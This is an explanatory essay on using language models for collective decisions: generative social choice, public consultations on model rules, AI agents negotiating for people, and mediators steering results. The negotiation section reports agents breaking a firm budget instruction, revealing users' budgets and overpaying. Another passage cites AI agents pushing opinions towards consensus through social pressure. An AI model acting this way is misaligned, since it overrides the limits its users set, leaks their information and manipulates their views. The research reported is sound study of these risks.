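*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write a short list of statements that together represent a population, including people who disagree. The method uses two kinds of query, one to estimate how well a given statement represents a given person and one to write the statement that would best represent a group of a certain size.

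Suppose the hospital wants five statements to represent 100 employees, one for every 20 people. The software writes a statement to get the highest possible rating from at least 20 employees. It assigns the statement to the 20 who like it most, sets those employees aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80. If 60 employees share one view and 40 share another, the first view gets three statements and the second gets two.

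Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure guarantees balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, let ω(i) be the statement assigned to person i. The guarantee is that there is no group S of at least n/k people, no statement α and no level θ such that

u_i(α) ≥ θ > u_i(ω(i)) for every i in S

No group large enough to deserve a statement has a statement α that would represent all its members at some level θ or higher when their assigned statements all represent them below θ. If such a group existed, all its members would still have been available when the software set aside the first of them, so the software could have written α. It would have chosen a statement at least as good for 20 people, so everyone it set aside in that round, including that first member, would have got at least θ. This contradicts the assumption that every member got less than θ.

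The guarantee gives a group of exactly 20 no claim if even one of its members is satisfied at that level, and its proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove a version that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would represent everyone but make the views look equally common. Their rule gives nine-tenths of the text to the majority.

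In a pilot, Fish and colleagues collected the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy and condensed them into five statements. They then surveyed a new sample of 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

This is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but none of these people had to agree with anyone on the other side. A list like this would show the hospital's negotiators which positions they have to reconcile, though they would still have to choose a rule.

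### Public input into a language model's rules

Developers of language models face a version of this problem on a much larger scale, because one set of written rules governs a system that millions of people use. Three projects have asked members of the public what those rules should be.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) proposes building a "moral graph" of values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation about the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should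 behave.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph | OpenAI's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | About 1,000 US adults | 500 US adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
| Form of the preferences | Proposed rules, and votes on other people's proposals | Descriptions of values, and judgements about which are wiser | Rankings of four answers to each prompt, with reasons |
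| How they were combined | Support within each of two opinion groups | A network of "wiser than" judgements | A search for patterns where people's rankings departed from the Model Spec |
| Change to the rules | A second constitution, used to train a research model | None in the study | OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest |
| Final say | Researchers from both organisations | The study made no binding decision | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

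In the Anthropic project, participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Two groups emerged, and the researchers favoured statements with support in both by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. This can reverse the result of a simple count. For example, if one group has 800 members and the other 200, a statement with 99 per cent support in the larger group and 40 per cent in the smaller has 87 per cent support overall but a product of only 0.40. A statement with 85 per cent support in each group has slightly less support overall but a product of 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is too harsh on the voting method, which gives the smaller group considerable power to block a proposal, though it does not help a minority too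 scattered to form a group.

Four researchers then merged and reworded the chosen statements into principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The project had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows individual principles in its constitution.

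Klingefjord and colleagues tried to identify the values behind people's opinions. A chatbot asked each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and helped them describe what they thought the AI should pay attention to. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each judgement that the person had become wiser added an arrow between the two values in a graph, and the values that people most often considered wiser ranked highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highly, although nobody had told the software to treat these women as experts, and their views might have lost in a majority vote. Eighty-nine per cent of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value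 didn't win.

OpenAI's participants ranked answers to prompts that the company had selected, without having read the Model Spec. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so part of the agreement may reflect that training instead of the Model Spec.

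Researchers and a second piece of software then proposed changes that would bring the document closer to participants' rankings. People were better at catching subtle points, such as participants' concern for a user who hinted at suicide, while the software could handle far more data. The internal reviewers also considered risks that individual rankings can't reveal, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a legitimate reason to overrule a survey, but it means that the company made the final decisions and the public's role was advisory. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

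### Language models that negotiate for people

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. People could instead let a language model negotiate for them.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, though one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

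Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. People with Haiku didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05.

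*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that stronger models got better deals in simulated price negotiations. Against DeepSeek-R1, a strong model for its time, three weaker models got 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, and paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers. Larger models in one family bargained better in this study, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance.

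The same simulations tested whether agents obeyed a firm instruction to reject any price above their user's budget.

| Buyer's agent | Rate of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall but exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend, then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included budgets too low for any sensible deal, so current models may do better in ordinary use. A hospital still shouldn't rely on a language model to enforce the rule that officers must never get access without a case. Conventional software could check each offer against that rule before the agent can accept it.

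It is less clear how much a user's instructions help. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions participants had written and refined, and found that warmer agents got better results. Agents may also settle too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that an agent represents its user well.

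In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people want to keep. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that could act for them. Forty-four per cent liked the adviser best, compared with 19 per cent for the delegate.

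The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's abstract that groups "only significantly increase collective surplus under Delegate access". Access to the delegate raised the group's gains by about 8 percentage points of the maximum possible, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. Players had 60 seconds to propose a trade and spent about 11 of them waiting for the AI, which left less time to consider an adviser's suggestion. With more time, people might get better results while keeping control.

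People who use an agent to bargain for them may also get a worse deal. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less than players presented as human, even when described as acting for a person. Most of the gap came from worse terms within agreements, so a hospital would miss it if it only checked whether each department's agent had taken part.

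These experiments concerned prices and tokens, where each side knows what counts as a gain. An agent negotiating disclosure rules would also need information about what privacy means to the legal department, and a ten-minute interview may not provide enough.

### Agreement on the result or only on the wording

People can endorse a statement without agreeing on what it requires. All three hospital parties might accept that "physicians may share records when it is necessary to protect patients", but the administration might take this to cover every emergency and the legal department only unconscious patients who can't consent. A mediator that maximises endorsement may therefore favour ambiguous wording like this.

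In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants rated their own positions before and after deliberation on statements that the machine had not written. These ratings converged, so people agreed on more than wording. Still, participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may endorse a statement because they consider it the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". That could be enough for a hospital, since a department can follow a rule that it voted against. But the participants' endorsement did not bind them to anything or change any law, and the researchers measured opinions immediately after the sessions.

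A stricter test would be to translate the statement into norms and ask each party to apply them separately to the same cases. If the legal department and the administration disagree about whether a physician may open the record of a conscious patient who refuses consent, they have agreed only on the wording and still need to negotiate the rule. Asking them again after a few months under the rule would show whether they still accept it.

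Satisfaction is an even weaker sign of a good deal when an agent has done the negotiating. In Project Deal, people represented by Haiku were about as satisfied as those represented by Opus because they could not tell what a better agent would have achieved. A hospital department could find out by having several agents negotiate for it in simulation and comparing the results.

### How a mediator can steer the outcome

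Whoever writes the candidate statements has power over the result, even if the vote is fair. Among the nine people whose preferences form a cycle, statement A wins when all three candidates are available, but C beats A by 5 to 4 if the mediator never drafts B. No one would notice that B is missing, because no one has seen it. Nothing in the Habermas Machine ensures that its candidates cover the range of opinion. A human mediator who works from a single draft has the same power.

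Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of steering in the citizens' assembly. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side did not shift significantly further in that direction. This result is reassuring but inconclusive, because the estimated effect was positive but imprecise, and comparing groups could not reveal a slant shared by all the statements.

AI can also steer people before they vote. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) cites research in which AI agents moved people's opinions towards consensus by increasing social pressure. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI that prepares people for a discussion and is told not to praise or criticise their views or try to make them less extreme. These instructions are sensible but don't guarantee that the AI stays neutral.

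Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. That would expose mistakes about what people want, but it wouldn't reveal that a candidate rule was missing. To address that, the hospital could let each party add its own draft to the vote, and it could run a second mediator, built on a different model, on the same opinions. If the two mediators produced different rules, the parties could vote on both. The legal department and the agency also have good reason to ask for a say in the mediator's instructions, its voting rule and the data used to train it if the administration buys and configures it.
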